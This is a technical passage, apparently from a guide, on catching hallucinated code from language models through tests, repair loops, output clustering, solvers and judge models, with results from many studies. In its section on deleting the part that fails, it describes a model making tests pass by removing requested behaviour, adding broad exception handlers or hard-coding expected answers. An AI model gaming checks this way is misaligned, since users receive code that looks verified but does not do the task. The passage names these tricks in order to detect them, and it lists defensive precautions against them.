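PyYAML's errors have no `short_message` method, but the line that calls it runs only if the file is malformed. A test with a malformed file would expose the mistake, because the function would raise an `AttributeError` instead of a `ValueError`. Without such a test, a coverage tool, which records the lines that ran, would still show that this line never did. It is worth requiring the tests to run every line that contains a library call.

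Tests of the output can't find the other two faults. A static analyzer can flag the unused `cache`. The docstring is false because `read_text` loads the whole file into memory, but only a reader or a judge model is likely to detect this.

Broad error handling can hide a hallucination even when the faulty line runs. For example, if a function calls an invented method inside a `try` block followed by `except Exception: return []`, it returns an empty list instead of crashing, and a test that expects an empty list passes.

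### How far to trust a survivor

Suppose 30% of a model's candidates are right. Five independent samples then contain at least one right candidate with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The pipeline still has to recognize it. If $p$ is the share of candidates that are right, $f$ is the share of wrong candidates that pass the tests, and every right candidate passes, then a survivor is right with probability

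$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

If 30% of candidates are correct and all of them pass, along with 20% of the wrong ones, the probability that a surviving candidate is correct is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14), or 68%. If only 2% of the wrong ones pass, it is 96%. The formula does not include the number of samples, so drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one candidate survives without making the survivor more likely to be correct. The figures in the table are for a pipeline that returns the first survivor, or nothing if every candidate fails.

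| Samples | At least one is right | Returns a right program, 20% false passes | Returns a wrong program, 20% false passes | Returns a right program, 2% false passes | Returns a wrong program, 2% false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 14% | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | 83% | 64% | 30% | 81% | 4% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 32% | 93% | 4% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 68% | 32% | 95% | 4% |

With the weaker tests, going from 10 samples to 20 barely improves the result. Better tests raise the result for five samples from 64% to 81% with no additional samples.

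Tests can also reject correct code, for instance by expecting a particular order or message. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes both kinds of mistake in tests used to filter many samples. If the weaker tests also rejected half of the correct candidates, a candidate that passed would be correct only 52% of the time.

The table's figures are still too optimistic, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model is right 58% of the time on half of the tasks and 2% on the other half, for the same 30% average, and that 20% of wrong candidates pass. A passing candidate is then right 87% of the time on the easy tasks and 9% on the hard ones. With five samples per task, the pipeline returns a right program for 47% of tasks and a wrong one for 38%. With unlimited samples, the figures rise to 48% and 52%, so the extra samples mostly add wrong programs.

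Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, generated at least 200 answers per HumanEval problem, filtered them with the original tests, and checked the survivors with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had more false passes, meaning answers that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Even with unlimited samples, several of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer. The false passes also followed the prompt's style rules, such as naming conventions and line lengths, less well than correct answers did.

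The best number of samples depends on how much harm a wrong program does. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests, the best number was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two samples are best if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good. The models in the study are old, but the limit applies to any model whose programs are checked with imperfect tests.

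### Cheap filters before expensive ranking

Running a full test suite on every candidate can take longer than generating them. Orlanski and colleagues tested whether a quick filter followed by a ranking model could replace the full suite. The ranking model reads a program without running it and scores how likely it is to be correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 128 candidates per problem. The table shows how often the top-ranked of 64 candidates was correct, and how many programs each method processed per second.

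| Method | CodeContests: correct | CodeContests: speed | HumanEval: correct | HumanEval: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model only | 6.3% | 23 | 81.4% | 64 |
| Syntax check, then ranking model | 6.6% | 25 | 82.4% | 67 |
| One test, then ranking model | 16.9% | 58 | 86.0% | 63 |
| Ten tests, then ranking model | 18.1% | 66 | 90.1% | 73 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.1% | 121 | 92.5% | 651 |
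| All tests | 20.7% | 3 | 96.0% | 22 |

The paper's main result is that filtering before ranking is 11.64 times as fast as running all tests, but its accuracy is 8.26% lower in relative terms. That loss appears to be an average across two ranking models and three benchmarks. On contest problems alone, the ten-test filter with the larger ranking model loses about 13%.

Most of the benefit comes from the tests. After ten tests, choosing the most common program did better than the ranking model on HumanEval and only one point worse on contest problems, and it ran faster on both. The syntax check removed about 1% of candidates on average, and the ranking model had already ranked most of those near the bottom.

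The tests caught programs that looked right but had bugs, such as using `/` where they needed `//` or removing items from a list while looping over it. Orlanski and colleagues did not count invented names, but an invented method can look just as plausible to a model that never runs the code.

They also report a false-positive rate for small random sets of tests. For code from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 86% with one test and 60% with ten. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 80% to 51%. These figures are most likely the share of passing programs that are wrong. They can't be the share of wrong programs that pass, $f$ in the formula above, because the smaller model's programs passed only 6% of the tests on average.

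On that reading, more than half of the programs that passed all ten tests were still wrong. Adding nine tests to the first removed only about three quarters of the false passes. Independent tests would have removed nearly all of them, but an incorrect program that passes one test is more likely to pass the next. New tests therefore help most when they cover a different kind of case, such as an empty list or a malformed file.

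A safer use of the quick filter is to run a few tests on every candidate, then run the full suite on those that pass. This accepts the same programs as running the full suite on every candidate. On contest problems, ten tests removed over 90% of candidates, so the saving would be large, but on HumanEval they removed only about 19%. Orlanski and colleagues leave this design to future work. They also did not measure the time spent starting containers or installing packages, which can take up most of the running time in a real project.

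### Filters without tests

Even without tests, a pipeline can also discard programs that crash. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs*, Seddik, Seddik and colleagues (2026) built a searchable graph of code fragments from 115,000 Python functions. For each task, a model wrote one program with no retrieved code and several more with code from different searches. The pipeline discarded programs that didn't parse, then those that raised an exception in a sandbox. From the rest, it chose the program whose numerical representation was most similar to that of the request.

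The researchers compared this with an oracle, an ideal selector that uses the benchmark's own tests to pick a correct program whenever the candidates include one. The table shows the average share of problems solved.

| Models and benchmark | No retrieved code | Best single search | Filters and similarity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, HumanEval | 49.0% | 55.0% | 59.8% | 69.8% |
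| Five open models, MBPP | 45.4% | 48.2% | 60.6% | 63.0% |
| Four closed models, HumanEval | 86.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Four closed models, MBPP | 76.6% | 76.8% | 77.6% | 81.4% |

With the open models, the method scored 5 to 12 points higher than the best single search, though it also had several programs to choose from instead of one. With the closed models, it scored almost no better than a plain request. On HumanEval, both groups of models generated a correct program for another 8 to 10% of problems, but the method chose a wrong one.

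The errors a crash filter catches also depend on which code it runs. Both benchmarks ask for a function, and running a file that only defines a function doesn't execute the code inside it. The filter would therefore miss a call to an invented method unless it also calls the function with a valid input.

Even then, many wrong programs would remain. Seddik and colleagues sorted the failures of three open models on MBPP and found that, without retrieved code, 50% to 75% were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. Retrieved code cut undefined-name errors for CodeLlama 7B from 138 to 65, but for DeepSeek-Coder 7B it raised undefined-name errors from 64 to 78 and type errors from 4 to 16.

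### Repairing from an error message

The pipeline can repair a failed candidate instead of discarding it, by sending the model the task, the program and the error message and asking for a corrected version. Arimbur tested this with seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and allowed up to four repairs. The share of problems solved rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP. The first two repairs produced at least three quarters of the gain. The error messages came from the same tests used for the final score, so the gains would probably be smaller on hidden tests.

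Repair rates varied widely by type of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of wrong answers. An undefined-name error identifies the faulty name, and the fix is often to add a missing import or definition. A failed test shows that the answer is wrong but not which step caused it. This fits the result from *PROBE*, where most of the gain from feedback came from fewer compilation errors.

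HumanEval uses few libraries, though, so the 77% is little evidence about invented methods in an unfamiliar library. The error message `'Path' object has no attribute 'read_lines'` rules out one name but doesn't give the right one. Recent versions of Python sometimes suggest a real name with similar spelling, which helps when the model has misspelled a name but not when its invented name resembles the real one only in meaning.

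Sampling again is the main alternative to repair. Arimbur compared up to four repairs with five independent samples on HumanEval:

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with new samples | Tokens for repair | Tokens for new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
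| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Repair used fewer tokens than sampling new programs in every case, partly because repair stopped once a program passed, while sampling always generated all five programs. Stopping sampling at the first passing program would narrow the gap. The smallest model did better with new samples than with repair, perhaps because it was less able to use the error messages.

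The wording of the repair request may matter too. Asking the model to work out what the error means and what caused it before writing the fix increased the gain from two repairs by 1.8 to 5.5 points for three models. However, the same model's score before any repair varied by up to three points between runs, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

Extra rounds of repair add little. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) allowed five rounds of repair without outside guidance and found that models fixed most recoverable problems in the first two. In later rounds, they made similar edits to the same lines. More reasoning didn't raise the share of correct fixes, and lowered it for most models.

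Repair also can't supply information that the model never had. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder 32B added error handling to existing code, with up to four repairs. Its pass@5 reached 84% with a basic prompt and 96% when the prompt included relevant context.

### Replacing one invented name with another

In an automotive case study, *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on a library the models didn't know. They asked for a Python program that turns off a car's windshield wipers when the hood opens, using a toolkit for vehicle software and a standard list of vehicle signals. They tested each model with a one-line prompt, a prompt that added 20 real signal names, and a prompt that also added a code skeleton with the right imports. After each failure, the model received the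 error and tried again, up to four times.

Seven smaller models produced nothing usable. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex failed with both simpler prompts, even after four repairs. The next table lists the main problem the researchers recorded after each attempt in two of those runs.

| Attempt | Codex, one-line prompt | GPT-4o, prompt with signal names |
|---|---|---|
| First program | `subscribe_signal` from `sdv.vehicle_app` | `sdv.sdk` |
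| Repair 1 | `subscribe_to_signal` from `sdv.vehicle_app` | `vehicle_app` |
| Repair 2 | `Vehicle` from `sdv.model` | `AppMetadata` from `sdv.vehicle_app` |
| Repair 3 | Missing asynchronous routine | `vehicle` from `sdv.model` |
| Repair 4 | `vehicle` has no attribute `Body` | The app has no attribute `logger` |

Codex replaced `subscribe_signal` with `subscribe_to_signal`, which also failed. Each error message ruled out one name, and the model guessed another. If a model is equally likely to generate any of 20 names and only one is real, a first attempt and four repairs will find it 25% of the time. Searching the library's function list once would usually work better.

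With the skeleton, GPT-4.1 succeeded after one repair and GPT-4o after two. Codex never succeeded and eventually reported that the task was impossible with the signals provided. The skeleton removed the import errors, and the remaining faults were mostly wrong uses of real signals, such as GPT-4o and Codex using `Wiping.System.Mode` instead of `Wiping.Mode`. The study covers only one task, so it can't establish how often repair fails in general, but it shows how a repair loop can keep producing new errors without getting closer to a solution.

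A pipeline can detect this by comparing consecutive errors. If a repair changes the name in a call and the new name doesn't exist either, the pipeline should look up the real signatures instead of trying another repair. *StateMirror* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents' tool calls, the commands they use for tasks such as reading files and editing code. It works out what each call requires of the environment and checks this before the call runs. Its warnings were right 94% of the time, and agents corrected 95% of the invalid calls after its feedback. It doesn't check calls to library functions, but a language server could provide similar feedback for those.

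### Deleting the part that fails

A model can also stop an error by removing the code that caused it. Suppose `load_numbers` must convert every value to a number, and the first candidate tries to do this with a function that does not exist. The comments show three possible repairs.

```python
values = yaml.safe_load(Path(path).read_text())
return yaml.ensure_floats(values)        # invented function

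# return yaml.to_floats(values)          # another invention
# return values                          # deletes the conversion
# return [float(v) for v in values]      # does what the task asks
```

`return values` passes a test with the list `[1, 2, 3]` because Python treats 1 and 1.0 as equal. It fails on a file that contains `"4"` in quotation marks, because the function would return that value as text. This repair removes the invented name but also part of the requested behavior. Wrapping the call in a broad `try` block or returning the expected answer as a constant has the same effect. The repair studies above report only passes and errors, so they don't show how often models make such repairs.

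Several precautions make it easier to catch:

- The tests stay outside the folder that the model can edit.
- Every repair has to pass all the tests, including those that passed before.
- The pipeline keeps some tests out of the repair loop and runs them only at the end.
- A reviewer looks at any repair that removes a call without replacing it, or that adds a broad error handler.

The best response to a failed candidate depends on how it failed:

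| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Unfinished output | Sample again with a higher token limit |
| Other syntax error | Repair once |
| Missing package | Check the approved list, and never install a package just to make the program run |
| Invented method or argument | Look up the real signature, then repair |
| Wrong answer | Repair up to twice, then sample again |
| Time or memory limit | Discard, unless the working program also reaches the limit |
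| Fault in the sandbox | Fix the sandbox and rerun the same candidate |

### Repairing one function at a time

In *From Code to Correctness*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented MGDebugger, which had a model split a failed program into a tree of small functions. The model derived tests for each function from the examples in the task, then repaired the functions from the bottom of the tree upward, so that each one relied only on functions the model had already checked. To find a bug, the model simulated running the function line by line and tracked the variables in text.

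DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solved 126 of 164 HumanEval problems before debugging. MGDebugger repaired 29 of the 38 failed programs (76.3%), compared with 20 (52.6%) when it didn't split them into functions. Telling the model only that its program was wrong repaired nine. MGDebugger could make up to ten passes through the tree of functions, with several model calls per function, so part of its advantage over simpler methods may come from using more tokens.

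Shi and colleagues also conclude that records of real execution distract the model. When they replaced the simulated runs with real ones, the reported repair rate fell to 47.4%. But the same table gives a final accuracy of 92.7%, which implies that 26 of the 38 programs, or 68%, were repaired. On MBPP, the difference was only five programs out of 164. The evidence against real execution is therefore weak, and simulated runs are particularly ill-suited to catching code hallucination because a model that invents a method can also simulate a result for it.

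### Agents that run their own code

Coding agents usually run tests and repair their code without being told to. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured how much this helps on 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. In one attempt, each agent could run tests freely, and in the other, it was told not to run them and the project's dependencies were missing.

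| Agent and set of 100 bugs | Fixed without running tests | Fixed with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 75 |

The average difference was 1.25 points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens without tests. The samples are too small to rule out a benefit of a few points. These agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have replaced.

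This result covers only the tests that an agent chooses to run along the way, so it doesn't justify skipping the sandbox. The agents could still read the project's source files, which contain the real function names, and the models probably knew popular projects such as Django from training. Lin and colleagues did not count invented names, and their benchmark still ran its own tests on every final patch.

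Those tests were a poor indicator of whether a bug was fixed. Claude Code's own tests had passed at least once for 81% of the bugs it failed to fix with or without execution, and Codex's had passed at least once for all of the bugs it failed to fix in the same way. Between 15% and 34% of the test runs after an edit ended in a setup error, such as a missing dependency, and gave the agent no information about its code.

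Long test output can also make an agent fix fewer bugs. A third agent, OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fixed 14 of the Lite bugs when its instructions allowed one test run, but only 6 with unlimited runs. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to test output filling the model's limited context. A pipeline should therefore return only the relevant error and the lines that led to it.

Unnoticed mistakes do more damage when an agent keeps building on its own code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation finished only about half of the chains, and fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way. Agent code that had passed verification was nearly as good a base for further work as human code, so the main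 problem was uncaught mistakes. The agents could barely tell correct code from incorrect code when they reviewed it. The pipeline should therefore run the project's full test suite in a clean sandbox after every request, before the agent starts the next one.

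## Choosing among candidates without trusted tests

Often a user describes a function and supplies one example or none. The sandbox can still remove candidates that crash, but several usually remain and return different results. The pipeline can then have the model write tests, or it can compare the candidates' behavior directly. Both methods rely on agreement as evidence of correctness, so they work only if wrong candidates rarely agree with one another.

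### Scoring with model-written tests

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model to write the candidates and a large set of tests, each with an input and an expected output. It runs every candidate on every test and groups the candidates that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of candidates in it by the number of tests they pass, then returns a candidate from the highest-scoring group.

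Suppose a model has to write `square(x)`. Two of its candidates return `x * x` and one returns `x * 2`. The model also writes five tests, and the last two are wrong.

| Test | Two candidates with `x * x` | One candidate with `x * 2` |
|---|---|---|
| `square(0) == 0` | Pass | Pass |
| `square(2) == 4` | Pass | Pass |
| `square(3) == 9` | Pass | Fail |
| `square(3) == 6` | Fail | Pass |
| `square(1) == 2` | Fail | Pass |
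| Score | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The wrong candidate passes more tests, but CodeT returns a right one because two candidates agree. With 100 candidates per problem, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems that one Codex model solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. At least one candidate was right for 92.1% of the problems, so CodeT still missed many that it could have solved. On the much harder CodeContests problems, the share solved rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

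Chen and colleagues state that the score assumes incorrect programs are diverse and seldom pass the same tests by chance. If two of the three candidates had wrongly doubled the number, their group would have scored 8 and the correct candidate would have scored 3.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

A model that misreads the request can write wrong code and then write tests that expect the same wrong results. The risk is greater if the model sees the code before writing the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw buggy code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug (3.84%) than tests that caught it (2.98%).

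The pipeline should therefore have the model write tests from the task description alone, without showing it any candidate. Even then, the model can misread the description the same way in both the tests and the code. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which a model's formal condition for checking answers used the same flawed algorithm as a wrong candidate, so the candidate passed.

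Filtering the tests helps with isolated mistakes. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) samples tests repeatedly, looks for results that converge, and discards tests that conflict with the consensus among candidates. A misreading of the task shared by most tests and candidates would probably survive both steps.

### Weighting tests by their agreement with other tests

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, give each test a weight instead of deciding whether it is right. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

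1. Set one test aside and rank the candidates by how many of the other tests they pass.
2. Compare every candidate that passes the set-aside test with every candidate that fails it.
3. Calculate the share of these pairs in which the passing candidate ranks higher, counting a tie as half.
4. Repeat for every test, and give no weight to any test with a share of one half or less.

The remaining tests get the weight

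$$w = \left(\text{share} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \times p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the fraction of candidates that pass the test. The last factor corrects a distortion that would otherwise give too much weight to tests that nearly every candidate passes or fails.

One of the paper's examples has eight candidates and ten tests. The three right candidates pass six, five and four tests, and the five wrong ones pass four, four, four, three and two, so counting passes leaves one right candidate tied with three wrong ones. Only the right candidates pass one of the tests. When each right candidate is paired with each wrong one, the right one ranks higher on the other tests in 10 of the 15 pairs, so this test gets a positive weight. Only the wrong candidates pass two misleading tests, and they rank higher on the other tests in none of the 15 pairs, so those tests get no weight. With these weights, all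 three right candidates rank above the wrong ones.

The second method repeatedly recalculates the ranking with the new weights and then adjusts the weights again. The table shows the share of problems solved when GPT-3.5 wrote about 200 candidates and 500 tests per problem.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 68.4% | 58.8% | 66.8% |
| CodeT | 78.0% | 67.9% | 71.9% |
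| Most tests passed | 80.5% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| ACES, single calculation | 82.9% | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| ACES, repeated adjustment | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.4% |

On HumanEval, the better version of ACES solved six more problems than choosing the candidate that passed the most tests. Sun and colleagues used different settings for the repeated adjustment on different benchmarks, so a new project may gain less.

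Model-written tests can also make the choice worse. On a set of LeetCode problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 20.7% with one candidate but 17.1% when the candidate that passed the most tests was chosen. The single-calculation version of ACES raised the rate to 25.0%, while the repeated version reached only 19.7%.

ACES needs tests that, on average, right candidates pass more often than wrong ones. Depending on the benchmark, 71% to 83% of tasks with both right and wrong candidates met the paper's formal version of this condition. On 52 MBPP tasks, the average test favored wrong candidates or neither group. The repeated version of ACES chose a right program for 16 of these tasks, and the simpler version did for nine. Weighting can correct for a minority of bad tests, but it is much less reliable when misleading tests dominate.

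### Grouping candidates by their outputs

Expected outputs are the part of a test that a model is most likely to get wrong, and a pipeline can do without them. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, ask the model only for inputs:

1. The model writes many candidates for the request.
2. It writes a varied set of inputs, without answers.
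3. The sandbox runs every candidate on every input and records the outputs.
4. The pipeline groups candidates whose outputs match on every input.
5. If the largest group's share of the candidates reaches a threshold, the pipeline returns any member of that group. Otherwise it abstains, meaning that it returns no program.

FunCoder's consensus step also compares outputs, but it always returns a program.

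Take the earlier function `mean_of_last(numbers, n)`, whose description doesn't cover lists with fewer than n numbers. Ten candidates might behave like this:

| Candidates | `mean_of_last([1, 2, 3, 4], 2)` | `mean_of_last([2, 4], 3)` | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 3.5 | 2.0 | Always divide by n |
| Three | 3.5 | 3.0 | Divide by the count of numbers found |
| One | 2.0 | 2.0 | Start the slice one position late |

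The largest group has a share of 0.6, so the pipeline returns one of its six candidates if the threshold is 0.5 and abstains if it is 0.9.

The result also depends on the inputs chosen. Without the second input, the first two groups would merge into a group of nine, and the pipeline would return a program at either threshold. If two programs differ on 5% of possible inputs, ten random inputs miss the difference 60% of the time and 100 miss it 0.6% of the time. But random inputs may rarely include a short list, so asking the model for boundary cases is worthwhile.

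A small sample also makes the share unreliable. If a behavior accounts for 40% of everything the model would write, it appears in at least six of ten candidates 17% of the time, but in at least 60 of 100 candidates less than 0.01% of the time. Ravuri and Amarasinghe prove that this kind of mistake becomes exponentially rarer with more candidates, though their proof does not address whether a common behavior is correct.

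The method was tested with 50 candidates each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The table covers the 212 LiveCodeBench tasks left after removing seven that accept several different outputs.

| Rule | Tasks answered | Wrong among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Return a random candidate | 100% | 65% |
| Return the largest group | 100% | 49% |
| Threshold set for at most 2% errors | 37% | 2% |
| Threshold set for no errors | 16% | 0% |

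The pipeline reduces the error rate from 65% to 2%, but it leaves 63% of tasks unanswered. Eliminating errors entirely raises the unanswered share to 84%. The candidates included a correct program for 69% of the tasks, so the pipeline often abstains even when one of its candidates is correct.

The thresholds were set using the same tasks that measured the errors, so the error rate would probably be higher on new tasks. Only 33 tasks were answered at the strictest threshold, and zero errors in 33 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

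Grouping can't detect programs that are too slow, because their outputs match those of fast ones. Slow programs accounted for about half of the tasks on which the largest group failed, and small mistakes such as `<` instead of `<=` accounted for about a fifth. The reported error rates seem to exclude slow programs.

### Searching for differences with a solver

A solver can search for test inputs that nobody thought to include. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of concrete values and records the conditions along each path through the code. A solver then searches for values that satisfy those conditions and make two candidates return different results.

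The pipeline first removes candidates that fail any example in the task description. It then uses a solver to compare each remaining candidate with one member of each existing group. If the solver finds no difference within 15 seconds, the candidate joins that group. Finally, the pipeline returns a member of the largest group.

One task in the paper was to find the largest product of any non-empty selection from a list. All ten candidates passed the supplied examples, but the solver found that for the list `[0, 0, -1]`, one candidate returned 1 and another returned 0, the correct answer. The solver eventually sorted the candidates into four groups, the largest of which contained seven correct programs.

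The table gives averages for seven models with ten candidates per problem. The row without supplied examples subtracts the average loss Cho and colleagues measured when they removed the first step.

| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Solver, without supplied examples | 78.2% | 60.7% |
| Solver, with supplied examples | 82.6% | 64.7% |
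| At least one right candidate | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Without the supplied examples, the solver does no better than CodeT, so its advantage seems to come mostly from those examples. Removing them also roughly doubles the number of cases where the largest group is mostly wrong, from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. It is therefore worth asking the user for even one or two trusted examples.

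A solver removes the need to generate tests, and here it took about eight seconds per HumanEval+ problem. It works best on self-contained functions such as `mean_of_last`. Code that reads files or calls large libraries is much harder to analyze this way, and invented APIs are also most common in such code.

### Keeping the judge away from the test results

A language model can also judge candidates by reading them. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such a judge with model-written tests for Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The tests come from the requirement alone. The judge receives the requirement and the code but not the test results.

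The pipeline groups candidates with identical test results, then scores each group by adding 0.6 times its pass rate to 0.4 times the highest score that the judge gave any member. It returns the candidate that the judge rated highest in the highest-scoring group. Scoring by group reduces the effect of inconsistent judgments. On the two benchmarks, the judge gave different scores to identical code in 5% and 16% of the pairs that Yang and colleagues checked.

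The next table shows the average share of problems solved for nine models, with ten candidates each.

| Method | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 54.0% | 53.2% |
| Model-written tests only | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Judge only | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Both, judge sees test results | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| Both, judge doesn't see test results | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| At least one right candidate | 71.3% | 77.8% |

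Showing the judge the test results lowered the score by about 4.5 points on both benchmarks. The judge tended to approve code that had passed and reject code that had failed, even when the tests were wrong. However, Yang and colleagues had trained the judge without test results and changed only its prompt for this comparison. A judge trained to allow for faulty tests might do better.

Such tests are too unreliable to justify discarding every candidate that fails them. They accepted 13% of wrong candidates on VerilogEval-v2 and 7% on ResBench, but rejected nearly half of the correct ones on both. The pipeline therefore uses the pass rate only as part of the score.

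### Estimating error from disagreement

Disagreement between candidates can show that a task is risky even if the pipeline can't tell which candidate is right. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measure the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs for the same input. If they differ, at least one must be wrong, which leads to the bound

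$$\text{disagreement} \le 2 \times \text{error}$$

where error is the probability that one program gives a wrong output. If two programs disagree on 30% of inputs, for example, the model's error rate on that task is at least 15%. The bound assumes that each input has only one right output.

The study, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested 16 models with ten programs per task and about 1,000 inputs. Ranking the models by the share of tasks with any disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share with any error. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval.

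Those two figures measure how well disagreement ranks models, not how well it identifies bad programs. Within a single model, the correlation between disagreement and error across tasks averaged 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. Some disagreement appeared on about two thirds of the tasks with errors. A team could therefore use the measure to choose between models on its own tasks without writing reference solutions, but it would need more evidence before trusting a particular program.

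Sampling more candidates reveals more errors, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes the model's output more varied, increased detection from 54% to 81%. At a low temperature, candidates may therefore agree mainly because they are nearly identical.

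### When wrong answers agree

Valentin and colleagues' results also directly test the assumption that wrong answers scatter. Error was lower when a model's programs for a task showed no disagreement, but it remained substantial. The average error for such tasks was 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% for all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs fail the same tests. If two programs each fail 5 of 20 tests independently, they should share 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 failures on average. Across 12 models and 224 contest problems, programs shared far more failures than they would if their failures were independent.

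The researchers then simulated majority voting. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what would be expected if the programs failed independently, and it was less than 30% of the expected gain when all the programs came from one model. Changing the programming language or prompt style mattered much less than changing the model. Nogueira and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by separate human teams also failed on the same inputs.

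Tests and judges also tend to make mistakes on the same problems. In the Verilog study, both chose a wrong candidate on 16.1% of the VerilogEval-v2 problems that had right and wrong candidates, 1.71 times the 9.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. Some problems are hard for both, so a shared misreading doesn't explain all of the excess.

Sampling more candidates doesn't correct a mistake the model makes most of the time. If a model misreads a request 80% of the time, at least six of ten candidates will share the misreading in 97% of cases. With 100 candidates, the wrong group will almost certainly meet an agreement threshold of 0.6. Adding a second model helps if it reads the request differently, because the largest group then makes up a smaller share of the candidates and the pipeline is more likely to abstain.

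Candidates can also agree because they use the same invented name. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. If ten candidates import one of these packages, each stops with the same error, and a pipeline that records errors as outputs would put them all in one group. The pipeline should therefore remove candidates that crash on valid inputs before grouping the rest. If none remain, it should look up the real name instead of sampling again. Comparing outputs, like running tests, can't expose false comments or redundant code.

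### Setting a threshold

The right threshold depends on what a wrong program costs compared with no program. Let $q$ be the probability that the largest group is right. Returning a program costs $(1-q) \times c_{\text{wrong}}$ on average, and abstaining costs $c_{\text{none}}$, so the pipeline should return one only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Suppose a programmer needs 15 minutes to write the function by hand. If a wrong program takes two hours to find and fix, the pipeline should answer only when the group is more than 87.5% likely to be right. If later checks catch a wrong program within 30 minutes, 50% is enough. If a wrong program wastes no more time than a missing one, the pipeline should always answer.

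The group's share of the candidates is not the same as $q$, because several candidates can make the same mistake. A team can estimate how the two are related by running the pipeline on past tasks with known answers. The following invented figures are for 200 tasks with ten candidates each.

| Share of the largest group | Tasks | Largest group right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 1.0 | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| 0.7 or 0.8 | 50 | 40 (80%) |
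| 0.5 or 0.6 | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 6 (20%) |

The team can then add up the cost of each possible threshold:

| Threshold | Wrong programs | No answer | Cost if a wrong program takes 2 hours | Cost if it takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 120 | 38 hours | 32 hours |
| 0.7 | 14 | 70 | 45.5 hours | 24.5 hours |
| 0.5 | 32 | 30 | 71.5 hours | 23.5 hours |
| Always answer | 56 | 0 | 112 hours | 28 hours |

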